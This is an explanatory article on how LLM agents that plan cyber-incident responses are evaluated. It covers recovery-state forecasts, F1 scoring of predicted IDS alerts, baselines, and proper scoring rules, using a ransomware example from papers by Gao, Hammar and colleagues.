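# Evaluating LLM Agents on Cyber-Defence Planning: Scoring Predicted Alerts and State Transitions

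## What does a language-model agent forecast when it responds to a cyberattack?

Incident response starts once an organisation knows an attacker is inside its network. Security staff have to stop the attack from spreading, work out how far it got, remove the attacker and restore services. They still do most of this by hand, often from playbooks (prepared lists of steps for known kinds of incident), which is slow. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) cites an IBM survey in which more than 60% of organisations took over 100 days to recover. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can sell back the key. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) notes that a delay of a few minutes in containing it may be enough for it to encrypt systems or reach other machines.

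Attempts to automate the planning of responses to cyberattacks go back to the early 2000s. Many methods, including reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error), need a simulator of the network, and an accurate one rarely exists. CAGE-2, a standard simulation in this research, covers only around 20 attacker actions and countermeasures, according to *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025). A large language model (LLM) doesn't need such a simulator, because it can read logs and write its response as text. But an agent that plans still has to compare actions before it takes them. The agents described here do this by also using the language model as a world model, which predicts how far each action would advance the recovery and which alerts the network's sensors will raise. If these predictions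 are wrong, the agent chooses actions based on consequences that won't happen, so researchers have reason to score the forecasts as well as the finished plans.

### An incident as the sensors record it

Hammar and colleagues print a condensed incident from a dataset they call CTU-Malware-2014, and Gao and colleagues use the same one. Two subnetworks connect to a switch, which also connects to the Internet. Every server runs Windows XP SP2, which is long out of support. Snort, an intrusion-detection system (IDS), monitors the network traffic. An IDS compares traffic or events on a machine with a list of rules and writes an alert whenever a rule matches. Another of the evaluation datasets uses Wazuh instead.

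The most important Snort alert contains a rule number, the malware name "Cryptodefence", the classification "A Network Trojan Detected", and a priority of 1, Snort's most urgent level. It also records a connection between port 1057 on the server at 147.32.84.165 and port 443 on an outside machine at 222.88.205.195. According to the incident summary, this is ransomware contacting its command-and-control server, the machine from which an attacker controls infected computers. Faulty but harmless traffic can also trigger the surrounding alerts, which report a web message with no declared length or a network segment of the wrong size.

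Gao and colleagues keep only two of these fields, the classification and the priority, when they forecast alerts. The example becomes "A Network Trojan Detected, 1". This omits the addresses and the malware's name, so even a perfect alert forecast would not identify the infected server.

The incident's origin is somewhat unclear. Gao and colleagues cite a 2014 paper on botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Stratosphere Lab's *The CTU-13 Dataset* describes that paper's data as thirteen captures from a Czech university in 2011, in each of which researchers deliberately ran a specific piece of malware. Fraunhofer FKIE's *CTU 13* lists seven malware families in those captures, and the ransomware CryptoDefense is not one of them. The server's address appears in the lab's running notes for one of the thirteen, Stratosphere Lab's *CTU-Malware-Capture-Botnet-50*, but the captures belong to a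 larger collection, so the log may come from elsewhere in it. The ransomware's name could come only from a Snort rule that happened to match. This hardly matters for a worked example, but it would matter to anyone who scores an agent against a response plan that takes the name as fact.

### What the attacker wants and how far recovery has got

To describe the attacker behaviour behind alerts, the papers use ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the MITRE Corporation. Its tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, such as Initial Access (getting in), Command and Control, Exfiltration (taking data out) or Impact (doing damage). Its techniques are the means of achieving those aims. For instance, exploiting a program that faces the public Internet is a technique for Initial Access. In the ransomware incident, the outbound connection points to Command and Control, and the encryption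 of files would count as Impact. The models were trained on far more examples of some tactics than others. In a conference presentation of their planning paper, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) counted 13,490 training incidents with Initial Access and 114 with Resource Development, the tactic of preparing tools and accounts before an attack.

The papers represent the defender's side with a recovery state, which has six entries that are each true (1) or false (0). Hammar and colleagues took these entries from D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defensive measures. The reference response to the ransomware has six actions, which correspond to the six entries. The actions come from the papers, while the states in the last column are inferred by assuming that each action completes exactly one entry.

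| Entry | True when | Action in the ransomware incident | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | the attack can no longer spread | Unplug the infected server and block traffic to the outside address | (1,0,0,0,0,0) |
| Assessed | responders know its scope and severity | Scan traffic from both subnetworks for other machines contacting that address | (1,1,0,0,0,0) |
| Evidence preserved | the forensic evidence is safe | Copy the server's hard drive bit for bit | (1,1,1,0,0,0) |
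| Attacker evicted | the attacker has no access and no malicious process runs | Wipe that drive, and take offline and wipe any other infected machine | (1,1,1,1,0,0) |
| Hardened | the same attack would fail a second time | Move all servers to an operating system that still receives patches | (1,1,1,1,1,0) |
| Restored | services and users are back | Restore data from a trusted backup, reconnect the server and watch it | (1,1,1,1,1,1) |

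An action can complete more than one entry, or none. In a denial-of-service attack, where a flood of traffic overwhelms a server, a good filter can both contain the attack and shut the attacker out. Patching a vulnerability the server does not have, or shutting down a machine unrelated to the incident, completes no entries. Hammar and colleagues call such an action hallucinated, meaning that it brings recovery no closer, even if it sounds sensible.

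Six entries allow 64 states, but the agent cannot move freely among them. Gao and colleagues' prompt for state forecasts includes the rule that an entry may change from false to true but never back. This keeps forecasts tidy but also prevents them from showing setbacks. If the scan in the second row finds another infected server, for example, the attack was never contained, and the first entry should be set back to false, which the rule forbids. The forecast also cannot show an attacker getting back in after eviction.

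### The problem in symbols

Gao and colleagues write incident response as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for acting in steps when one cannot see the situation directly. At step $t$ the network has a true recovery state $s_t$, which the defender cannot see. What the defender can see is an observation $o_t$: logs and alerts. The defender takes an action $a_t$, and the network moves to a new state and produces new alerts with probability

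$$P_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for what the attacker is doing, in practice the ATT&CK tactics and techniques. The formula includes it because the same action can work against one attack and fail against another. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier.

Each action has a cost $c(s_t, a_t)$, the time it takes. Isolating a server may take seconds and a full scan half an hour. The goal is to make the total cost up to $(1,1,1,1,1,1)$ as small as possible:

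$$J(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} c(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\tau$ is the step at which recovery is complete. The experiments use a cruder clock, on which every action costs one unit before penalties. The reference plan for the ransomware then costs 6.

This would be an ordinary optimisation problem if the defender could see $s_t$ and knew $P_\theta$, but it has neither piece of information. For example, whether unplugging an infected server contains the attack depends on whether other servers are compromised too, and the alerts may not have shown that yet. The agent therefore has to choose each action from the history of past alerts and actions alone, using its own guesses for $s_t$, $\theta$ and $P_\theta$.

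### One round of planning

Gao and colleagues' agent runs on a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, which is small compared with frontier models. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 50,000 instructions, each paired with a correct answer. In the ransomware incident, a round would go as follows.

The agent begins with an estimate of the recovery state, initially six zeros, and a guess at the attacker's tactics from a list of plausible ones. It can test the guess with little compute. For each candidate tactic, the model generates the alert pairs it would expect and compares them with those in the log. If every candidate has too few of its expected pairs in the log (Gao and colleagues give 60% as an example threshold), the agent revises its guess about the tactics instead of planning with a bad one.

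Otherwise, the agent proposes three actions. The prompt for this step gives the ideal order, from containment to restoration, and includes instructions to be concrete and disrupt services as little as possible. For example, one proposal might be to unplug the server and block the outside address, and another might be to patch a vulnerability that does not exist.

Now comes the lookahead. For each proposal the model predicts the next recovery state, then invents a follow-up action, predicts the state after that, and carries on until the predicted state is all ones. It does this three times per proposal and averages the cost:

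$$Q(\hat{s}, \hat{a}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \; \sum_{(s,a) \in q^i} c(s,a), \qquad M = 3,$$

where $q^i$ is the $i$-th imagined recovery and the hats mark the agent's own estimates. The agent picks the proposal with the lowest $Q$.

A single wrong entry in the state forecast can hide a wasted action, as the following arithmetic (not from the paper) shows. Unplugging the server completes one entry, and if each later action also completes one, the predicted recovery takes six actions in total. The useless patch completes nothing, so six actions still remain after it and the total is seven. The agent therefore rejects the patch. But if the model wrongly predicts that the patch hardens the system, only five actions appear to remain after it, and the two proposals tie at six.

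Lookahead is also slow. Simulating a six-action recovery takes 11 model calls, six to predict states and five to generate the follow-up actions, so simulating nine recoveries for a single decision takes 99 calls. Gao and colleagues report that producing a five-action plan takes about 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. This is a real drawback against ransomware that can encrypt files within minutes, and they name it as the main limitation of their approach.

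After choosing an action, the agent executes it, records the state and alerts that the model predicted, and receives the real alerts. If the predicted and real alerts differ markedly, a larger model, GPT-5.2, receives both sets and the incident description, then proposes revised tactics using only the list of candidates. The next round starts from this revised guess.

The loop ends when the *estimated* state reaches all ones, and the published algorithm does not check the true state at that point. A model that estimates ones too readily will therefore declare the network recovered too early, which makes its plan misleadingly short.

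The alert forecast affects the plan only through the guess about tactics and does not enter $Q$. In the equations in Gao and colleagues' paper, the forecast depends on the defender's actions, but the printed prompt template for it has fields for the system, the logs, the incident and the attacker's tactics and techniques, and none for a response action. In the running example, taking the server off the network should stop its calls to the outside address, and therefore the trojan alert. A forecast made from the tactic alone would still include that alert, and the agent could then mistake the mismatch for evidence of a wrong tactic when a successful action had caused it.

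Most of this method predates the 2026 agent. Hammar and colleagues had already used three candidates with three imagined recoveries each, and Gao and colleagues added the alert forecast and the revision of tactics. A later paper, *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026), gives each server its own six entries and replaces the single guess at each entry with a probability, which the agent estimates by sampling the model's prediction repeatedly. *STAIR* (2026) also plans by recovery stage. An LLM judges which stages are complete, and a router hands the work to a specialised agent for the earliest unfinished stage.

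### Three things to score

A language-model agent produces an alert forecast, a state forecast and a plan, and researchers can score each against a different reference. They compare the predicted alerts with the alerts in an IDS log, and the predicted state with a label that gives the correct next state. They compare the plan with a reference response, and record how many actions the plan needed and whether it achieved full recovery.

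Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on another. A model may correctly predict that a useless patch changes nothing, and earn full marks for the state forecast, even if all three of its proposals are useless patches. It may also predict the right alerts from the wrong tactic, since several tactics can trigger the same kind of alert. And an agent can produce the six correct actions despite poor forecasts, because the prompt already contains the ideal order.

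Gao and colleagues score both kinds of forecast with F1, a number built from two simpler ones. Take the alerts. Suppose the model predicts four different alert pairs, the log contains five, and three appear in both lists. Precision is the share of the predictions that are right, here 3/4 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the real pairs that the model predicted, here 3/5 or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean:

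$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67.$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't get a high F1 just by listing many pairs. If it listed 50 pairs to catch all five real ones, its recall would be 1, but its precision would be 0.10 and its F1 only 0.18.

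The same score can be calculated from counts. The three shared pairs are true positives (TP), the one wrong prediction is a false positive (FP), and the two missed pairs are false negatives (FN), so $F_1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) = 6/9$, or 0.67. This formula also applies to recovery states, where a true positive is an entry that both the forecast and the label mark as true. If the correct state is (1,1,0,0,0,0) and the model predicts (1,0,0,0,0,0), there is one true positive, one false negative and no false positive. F1 is again 0.67, although five of the six entries are right, because the four correctly false entries don't count towards the score.

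## How are predicted alerts compared with the real ones?

Before Gao and colleagues can calculate F1 for an alert forecast, they have to turn both the forecast and the log into something countable. The model's raw output repeats the whole prompt ahead of the new text, so they first cut the prompt off. They need this step because the prompt's formatting instruction looks like an alert pair and would otherwise count as a prediction. Next they search the remaining text, and the correct answer, for every string of the form "[Classification: ...] [Priority: ...]". They delete duplicates, which leaves a set of predicted pairs $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ and a set of real pairs $\mathcal{P}$, and compare the two:

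$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{\mathcal{P}} \cap \mathcal{P}|}{|\hat{\mathcal{P}}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat{\mathcal{P}} \cap \mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{P}|}.$$

Suppose the log of the ransomware incident contained 200 alerts of four kinds, and the model predicted three kinds. The numbers are invented, but the names and priorities come from a list that ships with Snort.

| Alert pair | Times in the real log | In the forecast? |
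|---|---|---|
| A Network Trojan was detected, 1 | 3 | yes |
| Potentially Bad Traffic, 2 | 40 | yes |
| Generic Protocol Command Decode, 3 | 150 | no |
| Unknown Traffic, 3 | 7 | no |
| Attempted Denial of Service, 2 | 0 | yes |

The two sets share two pairs, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 4/7, or 0.57.

The wording has to match as well. Snort lists one alert class as "A Network Trojan was detected", while Gao and colleagues write it as "A Network Trojan Detected". If the model used one version and the log had the other, an exact string comparison would count a correct prediction as one false positive and one false negative. Gao and colleagues don't mention normalizing the wording in their description of the metric.

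### Scores by tactic

Gao and colleagues report F1 for the five most frequent groups of tactics in their test data. "Access" in two of the rows is presumably short for Initial Access.

| Tactics | Share of test points | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal activity | 15.59% | 0.57 |
| Initial Access, Execution, Collection, Exfiltration | 6.92% | 0.86 |
| Access, Execution, Credential Access, Exfiltration | 1.71% | 0.86 |
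| Impact | 1.55% | 0.88 |
| Access, Execution, Command and Control, Exfiltration | 1.52% | 0.74 |

These rows cover only 27.29% of the test points, and the paper gives no overall score. No other group can be larger than the smallest one here, so at least 48 more groups have no published result. Weighted by size, the five rows average 0.69 and the four attack rows 0.85. The other 73% of points could score anywhere from 0 to 1, so the average for the whole test could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.92. Quoting 0.85 as the model's accuracy on attacks in general would be a mistake.

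Gao and colleagues attribute the low score on normal activity to the alerts being false alarms with no pattern. This may be part of the reason, but false alarms can be regular. For example, a badly configured server may trigger the same harmless alert all day. Another possible cause is that quiet logs contain few kinds of alert. If a log has just one kind and the model predicts it along with two others, F1 is only 0.5. Separating these explanations would require the number of distinct pairs per log, which the paper does not give.

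The score in the command-and-control row is also well below those in the other attack rows, and Gao and colleagues don't comment on it. If the alert test used the same 17,600 points as their test of state forecasts, about 270 of them are in this row. With that many points, chance is an unlikely explanation for the low score, provided the incidents are not near-copies of each other.

### What the set of pairs leaves out

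In the invented log above, the two correctly predicted pairs account for 43 of the 200 alerts. A forecast with the other two real pairs would have covered 157 alerts and had the same recall, because each pair counts once however often it occurs. One can restore the counts by replacing the overlap of the sets with

$$\sum_p \min(\hat{n}_p, n_p),$$

where $\hat{n}_p$ and $n_p$ are the predicted and real numbers of alerts of kind $p$, and dividing by the total number of predicted alerts for precision or of real alerts for recall. The model would then have to predict numbers, which Gao and colleagues' prompt does not request.

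Alert counts matter a great deal in incident response, because an infected server's trojan alerts should stop once someone unplugs it. But an hour-long log with a single trojan alert from before the unplugging produces the same pair as a log in which the alerts continue throughout. The pairs also leave out hosts, so if the first server's alerts stop and a second server begins contacting the attacker's machine, the set of pairs stays the same even though the attack has spread. They leave out order as well, so a scan followed by a break-in produces the same set as the reverse.

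The published definition also doesn't cover empty sets. If the model writes no pair in the right format, precision is 0/0, and if the log contains no pair, recall is 0/0. Evaluators have to decide whether correctly predicting no alerts scores 1, scores 0 or is left out of the average, and this choice could noticeably change the results for normal activity. The log's format can also produce empty sets. FKIE-CAD's *AIT Alert Data Set* stores its Wazuh alerts as JSON records with named fields, so a search for Snort's square brackets would find nothing in them. Gao and colleagues include incidents from this dataset when they evaluate finished plans, so the agent needs some conversion to compare alerts there. Even in the ransomware excerpt they print, only the trojan alert has a classification and a priority, though the excerpt is condensed and the full log may have more.

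The F1 score also depends on how results are averaged across logs. Suppose one log has ten pairs and the model predicts only one, correctly. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.1. A second log has one pair, and the model predicts it along with nine wrong ones, so precision is 0.1 and recall is 1. F1 is 0.18 for each log, so averaging the two F1 scores gives 0.18. Averaging precision and recall across the logs first gives 0.55 for both, and therefore an F1 of 0.55. Gao and colleagues define precision and recall for each sample and report one F1 per group of tactics, but they don't say which method they used.

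For a deployed agent, the definition would also need a time window, because more kinds of alert arrive the longer one waits after an action. As they arrive, the precision of a fixed forecast can only stay the same or rise, but its recall can rise or fall, depending on whether the forecast included the new kinds.

### Does the priority add anything?

The priority in each pair may be almost redundant. Snort's *classification.config* (2003) lists 34 classifications, each with a default priority. Ten have priority 1, sixteen have priority 2, seven have priority 3 and one has priority 4. Under these defaults, the classification determines the priority, so only 34 pairs are possible.

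Rule writers can override the default priority with any value from 1 to 2,147,483,647, according to *priority*, a page of Snort's current manual. They seem to have done so rarely, at least in the past. Geschke (2004), in *Alert classification and priority*, told Snort's mailing list that nearly all default rules set no priority of their own. Suricata's *Meta Keywords* describes the same arrangement for Suricata, a similar IDS, and its sample alert pairs "Potentially Bad Traffic" with priority 2, as Snort's file does. But an older edition of that page shows a trojan alert with priority 3, where Snort's file has 1. So the second field can differ between systems, even if it barely varies within one.

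This evidence is old, and the testbed from which Hammar and colleagues took their first training examples runs a later Snort ruleset, 2.9.17.1. They also had language models write most of their training incidents, and an invented log need not follow Snort's file. Anyone with the test data could check by counting how many classifications appear with more than one priority. If few do, the pair score is in effect a score for the classification alone, and replacing the priority with the rule number would make it more informative. In the ransomware incident, rule number 31033 identifies the Cryptodefence rule, whereas the classification covers all network trojans. However, using rule numbers would tie the forecast even more closely to one set of rules.

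### What the model reads before it predicts

The alert prompt has a field for logs, but both the preprint and the symposium version by Gao and colleagues print an ellipsis in place of its contents. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the log excerpt includes the alerts that the model has to predict. If it does, the prompt already contains the answer and the score means little. This could be checked in the script that builds the test prompts.

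The prompts are unlikely to contain the full answers, because a model fine-tuned on such examples should quickly learn to copy them, which would push F1 close to 1 for every group. F1 for normal activity is only 0.57. A partial leak is still possible, for instance if the excerpt shows the first few alerts of a log and the answer lists them all.

The test is weak evidence of whether a model can predict the effects of a response. The template has no field for the response action or the recovery state, although the paper's equations make the alert forecast depend on both. The action could still appear in the log or the incident description, whose contents are unknown. If it doesn't, a high F1 shows that the model has learned which alerts tend to accompany which tactics on a given kind of system. That is useful for checking a guess about the tactic, but it doesn't show that the model can predict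 which alerts will stop after a server goes offline.

The template is also ambiguous about the tactic. It lists Initial Access, Execution and Persistence as the tactics in use, then instructs the model to generate alerts for an attacker following the Impact tactic. Gao and colleagues do not explain which of these determines the row a test point appears in.

### A baseline that ignores the incident

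With so few possible pairs, a forecaster could do quite well without reading the incident at all. It would count how often each pair occurs in the training logs and then predict the $k$ most frequent ones every time. Let $\pi_p$ be the share of test logs that contain pair $p$, and $\bar{m}$ the average number of distinct pairs in a log. Pooled over all logs, this baseline scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\sum_{p \in \text{top } k} \pi_p}{k + \bar{m}}.$$

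Suppose, with invented percentages, that the three most common pairs appeared in 80%, 60% and 40% of logs, and that the average log had three distinct pairs. The baseline would then score $2 \times 1.8 / 6 = 0.60$, so the model's 0.57 on normal activity might be no better than the score of a fixed list.

A fairer baseline would be a lookup table with a separate list for each group of tactics, since the prompt names the tactics. Logs from the same kind of attack probably resemble each other more than logs in general do. If the top three pairs appeared in 95%, 90% and 80% of the logs in one group, again with three pairs per log, the table would score 0.88, which equals the model's best row. Gao and colleagues report no baseline for alert forecasts, although this one would take only minutes to build from their data, so readers can't tell how much the language model improves on it.

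The evaluation should also include a baseline that repeats the pairs already in the log excerpt. This would measure any leak directly. For an agent in use, the baseline amounts to predicting that the response changes nothing.

### Predicting the next event

Earlier research on security forecasting used a finer-grained target. Shen, Mariconti and colleagues (2018), in *Tiresias*, trained a recurrent neural network, a model that reads a sequence one item at a time, on records from Symantec's intrusion prevention product. They had 3.4 billion events from 27 days, with about 740,000 machines reporting each day. The network had to name the exact event that would come last on a machine, given the events before it, and it had 4,495 types to choose from. The score is the share of correct answers,

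$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{e}_i = e_i\right],$$

where $\hat{e}_i$ is the predicted event, $e_i$ the real one, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. With exactly one prediction per case, pooled precision, recall and F1 all equal this number.

The network scored between 0.81 and 0.83 on five days in November 2017, when it was trained and tested on data from the same day but from different machines. Shen and colleagues compared it with a Markov chain, which predicts from the latest event alone and scored 0.52 to 0.62, and with a model that uses the latest two events, which scored 0.54 to 0.67. So a very simple method got more than half of the answers right, and the network added about 0.2. Always predicting the most common event, which made up 9.85% of the test data, would probably have been right only about a tenth of the time. These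 comparisons make 0.82 much easier to interpret than the 0.86 of an alert model without a baseline.

The study also shows that a model's score can change without retraining. A model trained on 1 November scored 0.83 on 8 December and 0.90 on 23 December. Between those two dates, one of the three most common alerts, linked to a tool called DoublePulsar, became about ten times rarer, which made the new mix of alerts easier to predict. Shen and colleagues think software patches are the most likely reason for the drop. Because scores depend on the mix of alerts, two alert forecasters tested on different networks can't be ranked by comparing their scores.

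Next-event accuracy takes the order of events into account, but it can be too strict about it. Shen and colleagues describe a coordinated attack on three web servers in which the same exploit attempts arrived in a different order on each server, mixed with unrelated alerts. A malicious upload came just before a directory-traversal attempt in one sequence and just before an attack on WordPress in another, so a forecaster who understood the attack perfectly could still predict the wrong next event.

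### Comparing whole sequences

A distance between sequences is more forgiving. The best-known one, edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the predicted sequence $a$ into the real sequence $b$. One builds it up from the beginnings of the two sequences. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ predicted and the first $j$ real alerts, then $d(i,0)=i$, $d(0,j)=j$, and

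$$d(i,j) = \min\begin{cases} d(i-1,j) + 1 \\ d(i,j-1) + 1 \\ d(i-1,j-1) + \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq b_j]. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the real log has three scan alerts, then a web attack, then a trojan. The first forecast is "scan, web attack, trojan" and the second is "trojan, web attack, scan". Gao and colleagues' metric gives both an F1 of 1. The edit distance from the real log is 2 for the first forecast, which is missing two scans, and 4 for the second. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives 0.4 and 0.8, where 0 is a perfect match.

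Edit distance penalises forecasts too heavily when sensors are noisy. If a faulty application triggers one rule 500 times, the forecast loses hundreds of points for missing unimportant repeats. Collapsing each run of identical alerts into one helps. Alerts from several machines also interleave more or less at random, so it makes sense to compute the distance for each machine and then average the results. This also restores information about where the attack is.

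The comparison also needs a term for timing. Neuroscientists compare trains of nerve impulses with a distance in which adding or removing an impulse adds 1 and moving it by a time $\Delta t$ adds $q|\Delta t|$. The same rule works for alerts. If $q$ is 0.1 per minute, a trojan alert predicted five minutes late adds 0.5. Past 20 minutes, moving the predicted alert would add more than the 2 from deleting it and inserting the real one, so the forecast counts as a miss plus a false alarm. The choice of $q$ depends on how fast the response has to be.

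Other recent work forecasts the volume of alerts instead of which alerts will occur. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) adapts methods that financial modellers use for extreme events. It uses the number of alerts per minute, how much that number fluctuates, and its short-term momentum to train a model that predicts whether an attack will escalate. It reports early-warning signals in the timing of the alerts, which is lost when alerts are reduced to a set of unique pairs. Sokol's *Time series dataset for network security situational awareness* (2025) provides longer histories, built from alerts that organisations shared through the Warden system in 2017–2018 and 2023–2024.

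The language model agent could predict the kinds of alert, and a time-series model could complement it by predicting how many of each kind would arrive if nobody intervened. A sharp drop below that number after a containment action would be some evidence that the action worked, but it could also mean that the attacker has gone quiet or that the action cut off the sensor.

### Scoring probabilities

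All the scores above require a definite answer, so a model gets the same credit for listing an alert whether it gave that alert a 95% chance or a 55% chance. The difference matters for an agent that revises its plans when the real alerts don't match its predictions. If a predicted alert doesn't appear, that is strong evidence of a mistake at 95% but weak evidence at 55%.

Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the theory of scores for such forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if any other statement gives a worse one. Two standard examples, written as penalties for a list of $K$ possible alert pairs, are the Brier score and the logarithmic score:

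$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - y_k)^2, \qquad \text{Log} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[y_k \ln p_k + (1-y_k)\ln(1-p_k)\right].$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that pair $k$ will appear in the next time window, and $y_k$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If a pair has a 30% chance of appearing, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected Brier penalty of $0.3 \times 0.49 + 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.21$. The expected penalty is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 0. It is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. F1 lacks this property, because whether listing a pair with a 30% chance improves the expected score depends on how good the rest of the list is.

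Most of the possible pairs will be absent from any particular log, and this makes the raw Brier score look flatteringly small. The usual remedy is to compare it with a reference forecast:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{reference}}}.$$

The natural reference is a table of how often each pair appears under the given tactics, which is the probabilistic version of the lookup table described earlier. If this table scores 0.21 and the model scores 0.14, the skill is one third. A skill of zero or less would mean the agent should use the table instead.

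A language model that writes alerts as text doesn't state probabilities, but one can estimate them by running it repeatedly. Gao and colleagues sample with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6), so the answers will vary, and if a pair appears in 15 of 20 runs, its estimated probability is 0.75. If a pair never appears in the 20 runs but is in the log, the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty. Adding one imaginary run with the pair and one without it raises the estimate from 0 to 1/22 and reduces the penalty for that pair to $\ln 22$, about 3.1. This method needs 20 model calls for each alert forecast, in an agent that is already slow.

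## Can alert forecasts show which attack is under way?

Gao and colleagues' agent uses its alert forecast to test its guess about the attacker's tactic. This works only if its forecasts differ from tactic to tactic. If the agent would have predicted the same alerts under a different tactic, seeing them gives it no reason to prefer either one. F1 measures how well one forecast matches the log, so a high score doesn't show that the forecasts differ between tactics.

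### Two tactics with almost the same alerts

This example reuses the invented ransomware log, with its four kinds of alert. Suppose the agent can't tell whether the infected server is only receiving commands (Command and Control) or also sending out stolen files (Exfiltration). Responders need to know which, because wiping the server doesn't undo a theft of files. The probabilities below are also invented.

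| Alert pair | Probability under Command and Control | Probability under Exfiltration | In the log? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Network Trojan was detected, 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | yes | 1.13 |
| Potentially Bad Traffic, 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | yes | 0.94 |
| Generic Protocol Command Decode, 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 |
| Unknown Traffic, 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes | 1.00 |
| Attempted Denial of Service, 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | no | 1.00 |

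If the model lists every pair with a probability above one half, it forecasts the first three pairs under either tactic. All three are in the log, so precision is 1, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.86. That F1 is as good as most of the attack scores Gao and colleagues report.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the whole log under one tactic divided by its probability under the other. If the pairs are independent once the tactic is fixed, it is the product of the last column:

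$$\Lambda = \frac{P(o \mid \text{Command and Control})}{P(o \mid \text{Exfiltration})} \approx 1.06.$$

An agent that thought the two tactics equally likely before reading the log should now put Command and Control at 51%.

A better sensor would help much more than a better forecast. Suppose the IDS also had a rule for unusually large uploads, which fires in 40% of incidents with Exfiltration and in 2% of those with Command and Control alone. The model still wouldn't list this alert under either tactic, since neither rate reaches 50%. If the alert appears in the log, F1 drops to 0.75 for both forecasts, even though the odds become about 19 to 1 in favour of Exfiltration.

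One can also work out how long an agent would have to wait. If $p_k$ is the probability of pair $k$ under the true tactic and $q_k$ its probability under the rival, each independent log adds on average

$$D = \sum_k \left[ p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} + (1-p_k)\ln\frac{1-p_k}{1-q_k} \right]$$

to the logarithm of the odds. With the five pairs in the table and Command and Control as the true tactic, $D$ is about 0.046. Odds of 19 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of 2.94, so the agent would need around 64 logs. With the upload rule installed and Exfiltration as the true tactic, it would need about three.

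### A gate that tests only precision

Before it plans several steps ahead, the agent generates the expected alert pairs for each candidate tactic and compares them with the log. Gao and colleagues compute both precision and recall, but only precision has to exceed the suggested threshold of 0.6. If no candidate passes, the agent skips the lookahead, and GPT-5.2 proposes another tactic.

A forecast of one common pair passes this gate easily. Predicting only "Generic Protocol Command Decode, 3" gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4 on the log above. If 95% of logs contain that pair under every tactic, a model that always predicts only that pair passes 95% of the time, whatever the attacker is doing. A more informative forecast can fail. If the model predicts four pairs for Exfiltration and only the trojan and upload alerts appear, precision is 0.5 and the forecast fails, even though the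 upload alert is strong evidence for that tactic.

A minimum recall would block the one-pair forecast, but it wouldn't help in the worked example, where both tactics have the same precision and recall. The gate would have to compare the candidate tactics. For instance, planning could go ahead once the best candidate is several times as likely as the next, or once the leading candidates require the same response. If the prompt leaked the alerts, as discussed earlier, the model would also pass under any tactic.

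The step after a failure is a bit puzzling, because unless GPT-5.2 has a longer list of candidates than the one the gate has just tested, it can only return a tactic that failed.

Gao and colleagues also leave unclear what triggers the revision after each action. They describe the trigger as a "significant discrepancy" between predicted and real alerts, without giving a number, but their printed algorithm revises at every step. In their equation, GPT-5.2 receives the action and both sets of alerts, but the printed prompt has no field for the action, so GPT-5.2 may be unable to tell a successful action from a wrong tactic.

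### Why removing the revision did little harm

When Gao and colleagues removed this adaptation from the agent, average recovery time rose from 10.3 to 12.62. It rose more when they removed planning (to 16.2) or fine-tuning (to 20.87). Each superfluous action adds two units to recovery time, so the increase from removing the adaptation is equivalent to roughly one superfluous action per incident.

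They suspect that the effect is modest because the test incidents are short, typically five actions. This is plausible, since a revision after the last action can't change anything, which leaves about four useful revisions. But the alerts may also carry little information about the tactic, in which case longer incidents would hardly help. The first guess may also often be right. In the ransomware example, the incident description already identifies the command-and-control traffic, so there isn't much left to infer.

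The experiment can't separate these explanations, or even establish that the alerts caused the improvement, because removing the adaptation also removes the calls to GPT-5.2. That much larger model might improve the plan using the incident description alone. One control would be to keep the calls but supply alerts from an unrelated incident. If recovery time stayed near 10.3, the comparison of alerts would be contributing nothing. Another control would be to give the agent the true tactic from the start, which would show how much a perfect guess would help.

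### Naming the tactic directly from the logs

Gao and colleagues' August 2026 paper on digital twins provides some evidence of how well tactics can be identified from logs. They fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter model to read a system description and security logs and name the tactics. They tested it on incidents from four datasets and scored thirteen tactics separately. The last column below is recall divided by precision, calculated from their figures.

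| Tactic | Precision | Recall | F1 | Times named per true occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 0.938 | 0.974 | 0.955 | 1.0 |
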